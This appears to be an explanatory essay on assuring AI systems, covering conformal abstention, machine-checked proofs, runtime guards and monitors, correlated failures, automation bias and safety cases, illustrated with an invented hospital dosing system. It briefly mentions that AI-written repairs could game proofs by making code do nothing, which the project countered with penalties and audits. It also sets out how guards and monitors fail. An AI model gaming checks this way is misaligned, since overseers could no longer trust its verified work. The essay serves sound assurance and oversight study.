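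The remedy is to run the procedure separately for each group, with its own calibration cases and its own cut-off. This works if the system can tell which group a new patient belongs to, and it is practical at a 1% limit. At a limit of one in 100,000, however, each group needs 99,999 calibration cases. The hospital where high-risk kidney patients make up 0.5% of cases sees about 1,000 of them a year, so collecting enough would take about a century.

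A guarantee for each individual patient would be better still, but Angelopoulos and Bates report that no method can provide one in general without further assumptions. Patients differ in so many ways that the calibration cases may include nobody who closely resembles the next patient. People therefore have to choose which groups get their own guarantee, and any group they overlook gets only the average one. If a drug is dangerous mainly to unusual patients, an average guarantee is much less useful than knowing who those patients are.

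### Limiting errors among the answered cases

Conformal risk control extends the method from wrong sets to other losses. The hospital picks a setting that makes the system more or less cautious, and a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. If the loss can't exceed 1, the hospital chooses the least cautious setting at which

average loss on n calibration cases ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The last term is a small safety margin. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates with 1,000 cases, it lowers the target from the 10% limit to 9.91%.

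For the dosing system, the loss could be 1 if the system answers with a harmful dose, and 0 if it answers safely or passes the case on. At a limit of one in 100,000, the right-hand side is below zero until n reaches 99,999, so the minimum number of cases is the same as before. With exactly that number, the system must propose no harmful doses in the calibration cases at the chosen setting.

This loss counts harmful doses as a share of all patients, including those for whom the system declines to answer. If the system answers only a fifth of cases and harms one in 100,000 patients overall, it harms one in 20,000 of those for whom it answers. The hospital's claim is about the doses the system proposes, so it needs a limit on the rate of harm among answered cases.

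The error rate among answered cases doesn't always fall as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose the system answers 1,000 cases with ten errors, a rate of 1%. A stricter threshold might remove 500 cases containing only two of the errors, which would raise the rate among the rest to 1.6%. Angelopoulos (2026) warns in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly when this happens.

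The proposed repair depends on stability, meaning how much the error rate changes when one case enters or leaves the calibration data. If the effect is small, the hospital can lower its target error rate by that amount and keep the guarantee. Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90% accuracy on answered cases. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction.

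The correction in the ImageNet test was 0.006, which hardly matters for sorting photographs but is 600 times the hospital's entire limit. More data would shrink it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the possible excess falls as the calibration set grows and rises only slowly with the number of thresholds considered. But the 0.006 was itself an estimate, and Angelopoulos leaves a guarantee for such estimates to future work.

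Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a more direct method that suits the hospital's claim better. It starts from a strict threshold, calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the answered cases, and relaxes the threshold step by step until that limit becomes too high. The result holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%, instead of only on average. The first threshold must let the system answer about 300,000 cases, all without harm, or the limit will be too high from the start. Abstention therefore doesn't reduce the number of answered cases the specialists must review, but it does remove the cases most likely to make the system fail the test.

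*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two ideas, with one threshold to decide which cases the system answers and another to set how many possible answers it returns. For dosing, the first threshold matters more because a nurse can give only one dose.

### Language models that should decline

Language models often hallucinate, meaning that they give fluent but false answers. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) explains why accepting only the answers in which a model is confident doesn't by itself limit hallucinations among the accepted answers. Suppose a model hallucinates 10% of the time and is 90% confident in every answer, true or false. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a rule that accepts answers with 90% confidence accepts all of them, including the 10% that are false.

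A rule requiring 95% confidence would reject all the answers here, which is safe but useless, so Mohandas isn't quite right to conclude that any confidence rule would accept them all. The example does show that calibration isn't enough, because abstaining can lower a system's error rate only if its confidence also distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

In the paper's alternative, a program asks the model the same question repeatedly, and an automatic verifier checks each answer. The program keeps a running upper and lower bound on how often the model is wrong about that question. If the upper bound drops below the permitted error rate, the program returns one fresh answer. If the lower bound rises above that rate, or neither happens within 40 attempts, the program abstains.

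With Llama 3.3 70B, the program answered all the easy questions but abstained on half of the medium ones and all of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. The verifier found no false answers among those the program accepted. The program's guarantee, unlike a conformal one, applies to each question separately, so correct answers to easy questions can't offset errors on hard ones.

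However, the permitted error rate was 40%. Even at that rate, the paper's formula requires at least 17 clean answers before the program can accept a question. The reported average for easy questions was 9.3, so the experiment may have used a looser rule. At a permitted rate of 1%, the formula requires about 32,000 clean answers per question. The method also inherits the verifier's mistakes, and it can't help with a dosing model that gives the same patient the same dose every time.

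#### Medical questions with missing information

Some models can choose to abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice medical questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove details needed for the answer, and they added an option to abstain. People then labelled a sample of the altered questions and judged abstaining to be the right choice for 78% of them. The model under test abstained on only 13% of the questions where it should have, and 71% of its abstentions were correct. These figures imply that it abstained on about 14% of the sample.

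A model that abstained on questions at random would have been right roughly 78% of the time, so the 71% is no evidence that this model could tell which questions to decline. The difference could easily be luck, because the percentages fit a sample as small as 49 questions with seven abstentions. Machcha and colleagues, however, take the 71% to mean that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily.

The wider study mostly tested models of the GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 generation, and found that larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Turning on a reasoning mode made the Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should measure this instead of assuming it. Offering the option to abstain affected the models' uncertainty much more than removing essential information did. This is worrying because missing information is the better reason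 to be uncertain.

The study also calculated conformal sets of possible answers. Models with larger sets were generally less accurate, with some exceptions, including some results for GPT-4.1. This pattern is useful for deciding which models to distrust, but it is weaker evidence that set size can identify the individual questions a model should decline to answer.

### When the reviewers have too much to do

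A system can meet any limit on its own errors by declining to answer every case. Vendors should therefore report both the error rate and the share of cases the system answers. A hospital also has to know whether its staff can handle the cases the system declines.

The invented hospital has about 550 cases a day. If the system declines to answer 20% of them and each review takes ten minutes, the pharmacists need about 18 hours a day. If they have only eight hours, they can review 48 cases, so the system has to answer at least 91%. Franc and colleagues describe this approach, which sets a minimum share of answers and gives the lowest error rate possible with the available staff. If that rate is still over the hospital's limit, no threshold can meet both the error limit and the staffing limit, and the hospital has to add pharmacists, get a better model or use the system for fewer kinds of patient.

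Long waits start before the staff run out of hours. In a standard simple model of a queue, with one pharmacist and cases arriving at random, the average wait is 40 minutes when the pharmacist is busy 80% of the time and more than three hours at 95%. Late doses can cause harm too, so passing on one more case does more harm as the queue grows. Under Chow's rule, the system would then answer riskier cases on a busy afternoon than on a quiet morning. That may minimise the total harm on the day, but a claim that assumed a fixed threshold would no longer hold. The hospital should test the system at its busiest, and count late doses as well as wrong ones.

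Choosing which decisions the system may make alone can reduce the human workload. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a simulated design in which the AI settles only the scans it confidently classifies as normal and leaves the suspicious and uncertain ones to a radiologist. This means the AI could miss a cancer that no radiologist checks for, though any decision to recall a woman would still be a radiologist's. The radiologist's remaining cases are harder than average, and how much abstention protects patients depends partly on how well people handle them.

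### When there is no safe way to stop

The most general of Angelopoulos's results assumes some setting has zero loss in every case. Passing a dosing decision to a pharmacist nearly meets this assumption if the next dose isn't due for several hours. A self-driving car on a freeway has no such setting. At 65 miles an hour, it travels more than 200 metres in the eight seconds that a distracted driver might need to take over, and stopping in the lane may cause a crash.

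The failure rate for the whole arrangement is

share answered × error rate when answering + share passed on × failure rate of the fallback

If the car hands over in one case in 100, and one handover in 1,000 fails, failed handovers alone occur in one case in 100,000. Handing over twice as often would double that rate, so making the car more cautious could do harm. The extra handovers would be worthwhile only if driving on in those cases were more dangerous than handing over. If errors and failed handovers are equally severe, under Chow's rule the car would keep driving unless its own chance of failure was above one in 1,000.

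Such a system can gain more by declining early, while it still has a safe alternative. A car that can't cope with heavy rain should refuse to join the freeway when rain is forecast. The invented hospital has the same problem on nights when no pharmacist is on duty, because a case passed on at 3 a.m. may become a missed dose. It could have the system calculate the night's doses in the afternoon and pass on the doubtful ones then. Any dose that depends on a later blood test would still need someone on call.

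## Checking each answer and falling back when it fails

A system that abstains has to identify its own difficult cases. Alternatively, the model can answer every case, and a separate check can test each answer before anyone acts on it. A bad answer then does no harm if the check catches it and there is a safe fallback. The people responsible need less confidence in the model but more in the check, so this approach helps only if the check is easier to assure than the model.

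### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Suppose a ward needs at least ten nursing shifts a day, at least four of them senior. A senior shift costs $300 and a junior one $200. A program proposes four senior and six junior shifts, which cost $2,400, and gives an argument that no cheaper rota is possible. The argument is that ten shifts cost at least $2,000 and the four senior ones add $100 each, so the total can't be below $2,400. Anyone can check the rota and the argument without knowing how the program works.

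The argument is a certificate. For a real rota it might have thousands of steps, but a small program can check them with simple arithmetic. Solvers for logic puzzles can also supply certificates, including for the claim that a puzzle has no solution. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that certificates can guarantee such deductions, but point out that the conclusion still depends on the premises. If the ward needs five senior nurses but the premises require fewer, the rota is unsafe even though the certificate is correct.

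Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of answers that can be checked. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took experts months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader who trusts Lean's checker doesn't have to read those lines, and needs only to confirm that the final statement and the definitions in it mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

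If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, the model can safely retry any number of times. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a loop in which a verifier rejects a program and returns a counterexample, and the language model then tries again. The loop is riskier when the checker is fallible. Suppose it accepts every right answer and one in 100 wrong answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, about one in 900 accepted answers is wrong. If the problem is so hard that the model is right only 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

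#### Code delivered with a proof

A supplier can also send a program with a proof that it is safe to run, which the recipient's computer checks before running the program. *Keel* (2026) presents such a checker for small programs that users load into the core of the Linux operating system. The proofs may come from an attacker, so the checker has to withstand deliberately malformed ones.

Keel's developers tested it on about 64 million altered certificates, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same tests triggered internal warnings in a rival checker, which halt any machine configured to stop on them. The developers also proved that Keel rejects every input that doesn't meet its specification.

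### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Until recently, few programs came with proofs because people had to write the proofs themselves. The seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) reports that, in a project with a partner called Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

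Many libraries already have a fuzz test, a small program that feeds random bytes to the library to see whether anything crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turned these tests into theorems instead of writing specifications by hand. Software combined each compiled test with a mathematical description of the processor and the operating system, and generated the statement that the test never fails. Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program, Rocq, checked it.

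The proofs cover 239 test programs. For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, each program finishes normally, with no memory errors and no failed internal checks, whatever the memory layout and however the modelled operating system responds. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not establish this. Some tests also compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original, and for those the proof shows that the two always match.

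A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million. During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. It repaired each affected library and proved the repaired version correct.

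This made it possible to cheat, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and audited every change.

Anyone relying on these proofs still has to trust the tests and theorem statements, the descriptions of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker and the computer it runs on. The descriptions cover only single-threaded programs on RISC-V, a family of processors. OpenNET adds that the guarantee does not cover problems with multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) or misbehaving hardware.

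### What a valid proof of the wrong statement is worth

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz test was never meant to be a specification. They illustrate this with a small library they wrote, whose test opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. A valid proof shows that this is safe for every input up to 64 megabytes, but the library is still dangerous for ordinary programs that read in several steps. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end, because the library compares each request with the file's full length instead of the 24 bytes remaining.

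They also measured what share of each real library's functions appear in its test. The average across 29 of the libraries was 22.1%, with a range of 0% to 100%. A function that is missing from the test isn't necessarily faulty, but the proof gives no reason to think it is safe.

Their remedy is a test that turns its input into any permitted sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library correctly. These tests include 89.3% of the functions on average. None has been proved yet, and they will be harder to prove than the originals. In the small example, the prover would first have to establish that the current position never passes the end of the file, however many reads occur. Running them as ordinary tests has already uncovered new bugs.

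A valid proof of the wrong statement is therefore only as useful as that statement is to the user. The proof is a very strong guarantee for somebody who uses a library exactly as its test does, but it may be useless to somebody who uses the library differently. In that case, the word "verified" can do harm by discouraging further tests.

The statement can also be wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), one side of a public dispute, alleges that the formal specification of an encryption library computes a different function from the official US standard. If so, a finished proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong function. The developers had also set the proof tool to accept the match between code and specification without proof.

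*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote proofs about part of a compression library over 1,595 sessions, while people kept authority over the specifications. This is a sensible division of labour, and the invented hospital could adopt it. Its pharmacists need to read and approve the sentence that a proof about its dosing software establishes, but they don't need to read the proof itself.

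### Taking over while recovery is still possible

For decisions such as choosing a patient's dose, a guard can check whether the proposed action is clearly unsafe, but no certificate can show that 6 milligrams is the right dose for that particular patient.

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex, unassured controller proposes each action. A simple monitor checks whether the action would keep the system inside a safe envelope, and if not, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers have to assure the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers, but not the complex controller.

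The envelope has to be smaller than the set of situations that are not yet harmful, because the backup needs time to work. A car travelling at 30 metres a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs

30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres

to stop. If the switch to the backup takes half a second, the car covers another 15 metres first. The monitor must therefore act when an obstacle is at least 90 metres away. If it waits until 80 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 11 metres a second, even though the monitor, the backup and the brakes all work.

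#### A drone with a guard

In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) applied the design to a surveillance drone. The drone flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours of simulation. A backup took over 109 times, each time preventing a possible failure. The unassured controllers were still in charge more than 96% of the time, so the guard reduced performance only slightly.

However, the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In those cases the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer didn't run the backup program soon enough. The researchers expected that an operating system with guaranteed response times would prevent this. Until someone shows that it does, the crashes are evidence against assuming that a correct monitor makes a system safe. The reasoning about the switch depended on the backup starting on time, just as the car's 90 metres depends on a half-second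 delay.

#### When the guard itself causes trouble

A guard can also intervene when it shouldn't. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automatic emergency braking, a plausible guard for a self-driving car because it can work with a simple sensor and well-understood physics. But it can brake for a harmless object, and the sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision. It also covers only some dangers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, such systems prevented some rear-end crashes but gave no protection when one car crossed another's path at a junction.

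Adding a layer can make the interventions gentler. In one example, a car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. A third system between them could treat the object as a possible hazard earlier and have the car change lanes. This middle system can use machine learning, because it only has to reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake. But engineers have to design the layers together, or the main system will keep choosing manoeuvres that trigger the brake.

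Dai and colleagues also require each warning signal to have an action chosen in advance and a person responsible for dealing with it. If the invented hospital's guard blocks a dose at 3 a.m., a nurse has to know whether to use the printed dosing chart or wake a pharmacist.

#### How much testing a guard saves

Suppose the hospital wants to show that the dosing model proposes a harmful dose in at most one in 1,000 cases, and that a guard stops at least 99% of those doses. If the hospital's limit of one in 100,000 applied to harmful doses that get past the guard, meeting both targets would satisfy it.

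By the rule of three, the hospital needs only 3,000 cases without a harmful dose to show, with 95% confidence, that the model errs at most once in 1,000 cases. Showing that the guard misses at most 1 in 100 harmful doses takes about 300 harmful doses, all of them stopped. But a model that errs once in 1,000 cases needs 300,000 cases to produce 300 harmful doses, and the hospital could have shown the same overall level of safety with that many cases and no guard.

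A guard therefore makes patients safer but doesn't automatically make safety easier to demonstrate. That becomes easier when the hospital can justify the guard in some other way, such as by proving that a rule always works, or by testing the guard on artificial harmful doses and arguing that they resemble the real ones.

### Guards that depend on learned perception

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a guard needs a description of the current situation, such as where the other cars are, and an account of how things behave, such as how fast cars can brake. People can usually write the account of behavior themselves. The difficulty is getting the description of the situation right, because "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

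For some systems, ordinary instruments provide the first part. If a drone is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can determine its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system assuredly guarded.

A self-driving car usually has to recognise pedestrians with machine learning. If the guard uses the same recognition software and the software misses a pedestrian, the guard approves the car's path as if the road were empty. Suppose the car chooses a dangerous manoeuvre once in 1,000 encounters and misses the pedestrian once in 10,000. A perfect guard against dangerous manoeuvres would eliminate the first problem but would not reduce the second.

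Bloomfield and Rushby find the resulting choice for designers uncomfortable, because guards without machine learning may be assurable but crude, whereas nobody knows how to assure guards that use it, though these can act earlier and more smoothly. For the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend an approach that is still a research proposal, in which systems use their current picture of the world to predict the next sensor readings. A large gap between the predicted and actual readings would suggest that the picture was wrong, and a slower, more careful process could then take over.

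The invented hospital has the same problem. If a laboratory reports a kidney result in the wrong units, the model may propose too high a dose, and a guard that uses the same result will approve it. A guard that compares the dose with the patient's previous doses and clotting tests is more likely to stop it, because the unit error doesn't affect those numbers.

### Two checks can fail together

If one check misses one harmful dose in 1,000, it seems that two should miss only one in a million. That holds if they miss cases independently. If a tenth of each check's misses are shared, the probability that both miss is

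0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse.

This can happen even if the two checks share no designer or faulty part. Suppose that 1% of harmful doses are hard to recognise, and that each check misses a tenth of those but none of the easy ones. Each check then misses one in 1,000 harmful doses overall. Even if their misses are independent within the hard group, both checks miss 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all harmful doses, again one in 10,000. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that independently developed programs can fail together for this reason, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

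#### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random cases.

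Each version failed on only about 700 of the million cases on average, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two of those cases.

Redundancy still helped. If three of these versions, picked at random, voted on each answer, they would fail on about 37 cases in a million. A single version would fail 19 times as often. If the versions failed independently, the three would fail on only about one case in a million. The experiment used student programs for one problem, so the ratios won't carry over to other systems, but it shows that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying their programs' failure probabilities.

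Testing cannot easily justify the assumption that programs fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three programs that run once a second and vote, each failing once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If nothing is known about their independence, the chance could be anything up to about 1%. To rule out the higher probabilities, testers would have to show that any two programs fail together less often than the whole system is allowed to fail, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

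Separately built AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Using a second vendor's model to check the first is probably better than no check, but a hospital shouldn't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both models will be wrong, because that assumes their errors are independent.

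#### A guard that may have no faults

There is one case where multiplying is legitimate. A very simple guard might have no faults at all, and in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby worked out the consequences. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 cases, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the guard has any fault. At worst, a faulty guard misses every one of the model's failures. The expected failure rate is then at most

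0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. This avoids the usual trap because whether the guard has a fault doesn't change from case to case, so hard cases can't make it more likely.

However, the 1% is a judgement about the guard, and the average combines two very different outcomes. Either the guard is perfect and nothing gets through, or it is faulty and every patient could face a one in 1,000 risk until somebody notices. The argument also applies only to failures the guard is supposed to stop, such as doses above the 15-milligram maximum.

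### How well people check an AI system

In a hospital, the most obvious check on the software's answer is a pharmacist. People can have information the software lacks, such as that a patient looks unwell or that the chart belongs to someone else. But they are a weaker check than they appear if they see the software's answer first.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent thought. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

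| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion from the machine. Their errors were far from independent of the machine's.

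People are even more likely to miss something when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for objects in images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. If a system meets the hospital's limit, a pharmacist reviewing its proposals would see one harmful dose in 100,000, and might work for years without seeing one. We can't assume that the pharmacist would catch such a dose 99% of the time.

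As with its specialists, the hospital can measure this by hiding harmful doses among those the pharmacist reviews, provided it intercepts any that the pharmacist approves. For the riskiest patients, it could also have the pharmacist write down a dose before seeing the system's. That takes longer, but it gives the hospital a second opinion that the system's dose hasn't influenced.

#### The Swedish mammography trial

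People and AI can still do well together. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026).

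The extra detections may not all have helped the women, since some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are better evidence of benefit, because they include cancers that screening missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the new arrangement finds more cancers, and little sign that it misses more of the dangerous ones.

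The study's great strength for assurance is that it tested the radiologists and the software working together, so its results already include any harm from radiologists trusting the software too much. A hospital that measured each separately would have had to guess how they would affect each other.

The trial can't rule out rare failures. Each group had about 53,000 women, so a kind of error that never occurred in the AI group could still affect up to one woman in 18,000, at 95% confidence. Results might also differ with a new version of the software or at a clinic with less experienced radiologists.

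### Trusting the guard or assuring the model

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the dependability perspective. In its pure form, it relies entirely on what surrounds the AI model and does not count on the model behaving well. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, where the aim is to assure the model itself through careful training, testing and analysis. They regard these as the ends of a spectrum and compare their end to the older practice of putting bought-in software of unknown quality inside critical systems and building protections around it.

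The case for relying on guards is strongest when the danger is easy to state and simple instruments can detect it, as with a drone's airspace or a maximum dose. The model can then change every month without affecting that case. The case weakens once detecting the danger requires the same understanding as the model's own task. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that general-purpose language models can be guarded only weakly, for very general properties such as ethics and law, because nobody knows in advance where people will use them.

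They also argued in 2024 that language models have no model of the world and are "therefore completely unpredictable". That claim now looks too strong, given what such models have since proved. But solving hard problems doesn't limit how often a model makes dangerous mistakes, so their reason for wanting guards still holds.

The dosing system needs both a guard and evidence about the model. Suppose the model proposes three harmful doses in 100,000 cases. Two are gross errors, such as ten times the usual dose, and the third would be normal for most patients but is too much for a particular frail one. A simple guard can stop the gross errors, but a guard that could stop the third would have to contain almost as much information about dosing as the model does. The hospital therefore needs evidence about the model for that kind of error.

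The hospital could set a separate limit for each kind of error, much as aviation regulators do for each level of severity. For gross overdoses, which are the most likely to kill, it could set a limit far below one in 100,000 and rely mainly on a guard simple enough to prove correct. For subtler errors that staff can usually notice and treat, it might accept one in 10,000, which it could demonstrate by running 30,000 cases without such an error. This would be looser than its present limit, so doctors and patients would have to agree that the subtler errors are less serious.

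## Writing the assurance case and judging it

By now the invented hospital could have a proof about its maximum dose, a long test, a guard, and pharmacists who review some of the proposals. An assurance case is the written argument that together these show harmful doses are rare enough, which none of them shows alone. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the first safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

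*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, as a test report does. An argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, and it is the part people most easily leave out. If a vendor reports a million harmless doses, the hospital still needs a reason to think the patients who received them resembled its own.

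### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which engineers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, is a common way to draw a case as a diagram. Its main elements are:

| Element | Shape | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | At most one proposed dose in 100,000 is harmful |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Multiply the model's error rate by the share of errors that the guard misses |
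| Solution (evidence) | Circle | The report of the test |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Adults on the hospital's own wards |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The laboratory reports in the expected units |

Arrows lead from the top goal down through sub-goals until every branch ends in a piece of evidence. A small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet.

Drawing the case as a diagram makes some gaps easier to see. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI systems that links the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly to evidence, with no argument connecting them. A reader can't tell why passing the chosen tests would rule out attacks that the testers never tried.

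### A short case for the invented dosing system

In this assurance case, "the system" means the trained model, the few lines of code that limit its dose, and the guard. A dose counts as proposed only if it gets past the guard. The top claim includes the one the hospital wrote earlier, that at most one proposed dose in 100,000 is harmful, with 95% confidence. It also includes a new claim that no proposed dose exceeds 15 milligrams. The context records the wards and patients that the top claim covers, the software version, and the definition of a harmful dose.

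The strategy for the error rate is

harmful doses proposed = harmful doses before the guard × share that the guard misses

The first draft of the case has four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No proposed dose exceeds 15 milligrams, whatever the input | A machine-checked proof about the code that limits the dose | 0.5% |
| Before the guard, at most one dose in 10,000 is harmful | 39,000 cases drawn from the operational profile, none harmful | 2% |
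| The guard stops at least 90% of harmful doses | 38 harmful doses that specialists made up, all stopped | 2% |
| The system is used only in the conditions for which the hospital tested it | Daily checks on patients and inputs, and a rehearsed way to switch the system off | 0.5% |

The test sizes come from the formula behind the rule of three, with 2% in place of 5%. The four doubts add up to 5%, and adding them is safe even if they are related. The total is only rough because it combines the chances that a test would mislead (the 2% figures) with somebody's judgement (the 0.5% figures).

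#### Two reasons to doubt it

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the case. One defeater for the third sub-claim is that the specialists invented mostly gross errors, such as ten times the usual dose, which are easy for the guard to detect. Many real errors may be subtler, such as an ordinary dose for a very frail patient.

The hospital tests the guard again with 90 harmful doses modelled on mistakes that the dosing model made during development. The guard stops 60. This is good evidence that it stops at least half of such doses, but the claim that it stops 90% is clearly false. To keep the same top claim, the hospital must now show that the model errs at most once in 50,000 cases, which takes about 196,000 clean cases instead of 39,000. At five minutes per specialist per case, the extra reviews would take one person about twenty years.

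Another defeater concerns the second sub-claim. Doctors chose the test patients' earlier doses, so the test may lack clotting results that the system's own doses will cause.

The hospital answers this with a three-month pilot on one ward, where a pharmacist checks every dose before a nurse gives it. In one case in 200, the patient's clotting result is outside the tested range, so the hospital changes the software to send such cases to a pharmacist. Results inside the range could still become more or less common than they were in the test. The assurance case should record this remaining doubt, and the daily checks should look for such a change.

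The first answer changed two sub-claims and the size of a test, and the second changed the software. A paragraph explaining that the specialists were experienced would have changed nothing, so a reviewer should give it almost no weight.

### How to review a case

A reviewer should begin by comparing the claim with how the system is actually used. The claim for the hospital in the invented example covers adults on its wards, so the reviewer could take a week of logs and count the proposals for children and outpatients. If an outpatient clinic has started using the system, even a flawless case gives no assurance about the clinic's patients.

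The reviewer then checks the logic by supposing that every sub-claim is true and looking for a way the top claim could still be false. The multiplication in the dosing case works because the hospital measured the guard on harmful doses. Measuring how often the guard was right across all doses would have been useless, because when one dose in 10,000 is harmful, a guard that never stops anything is right 99.99% of the time.

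The evidence must also apply to the version that will be used for patients. The reviewer can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested files with one of the installed files, including the guard's settings and the code that reads laboratory results. This is harder when a model runs on its supplier's computers. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may then update it without notice, so the hospital needs a contract that fixes the version or at least requires the supplier to warn of updates.

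A reviewer can usually tell from the record of defeaters whether anybody looked for doubts. The reviewer should find out who raised each defeater, whether that person stood to gain from approval, and what changed because of it. If no doubt about a complicated system ever led to another test or a new design, the case probably had no serious critics. It helps if the reviewer writes down their own doubts before reading the team's list, since the list will influence which doubts they think of.

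The last check is for confidence that comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the hospital runs two tests of the model, each with a 5% chance of misleading. If the tests were independent, the chance that both mislead would be 0.25%. But if the same specialists judged both tests, and there is a 3% chance that they share a mistaken idea of what harms patients, then the chance that both mislead is at least 3%, which is twelve times as high. A third test judged by the same specialists would barely reduce it.

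### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had produced the aircraft's safety case, which was meant to find dangers of exactly this kind.

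Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors, and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems had handed over the safety case with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly. The number of open hazards alone would have given a reviewer grounds to reject the safety case.

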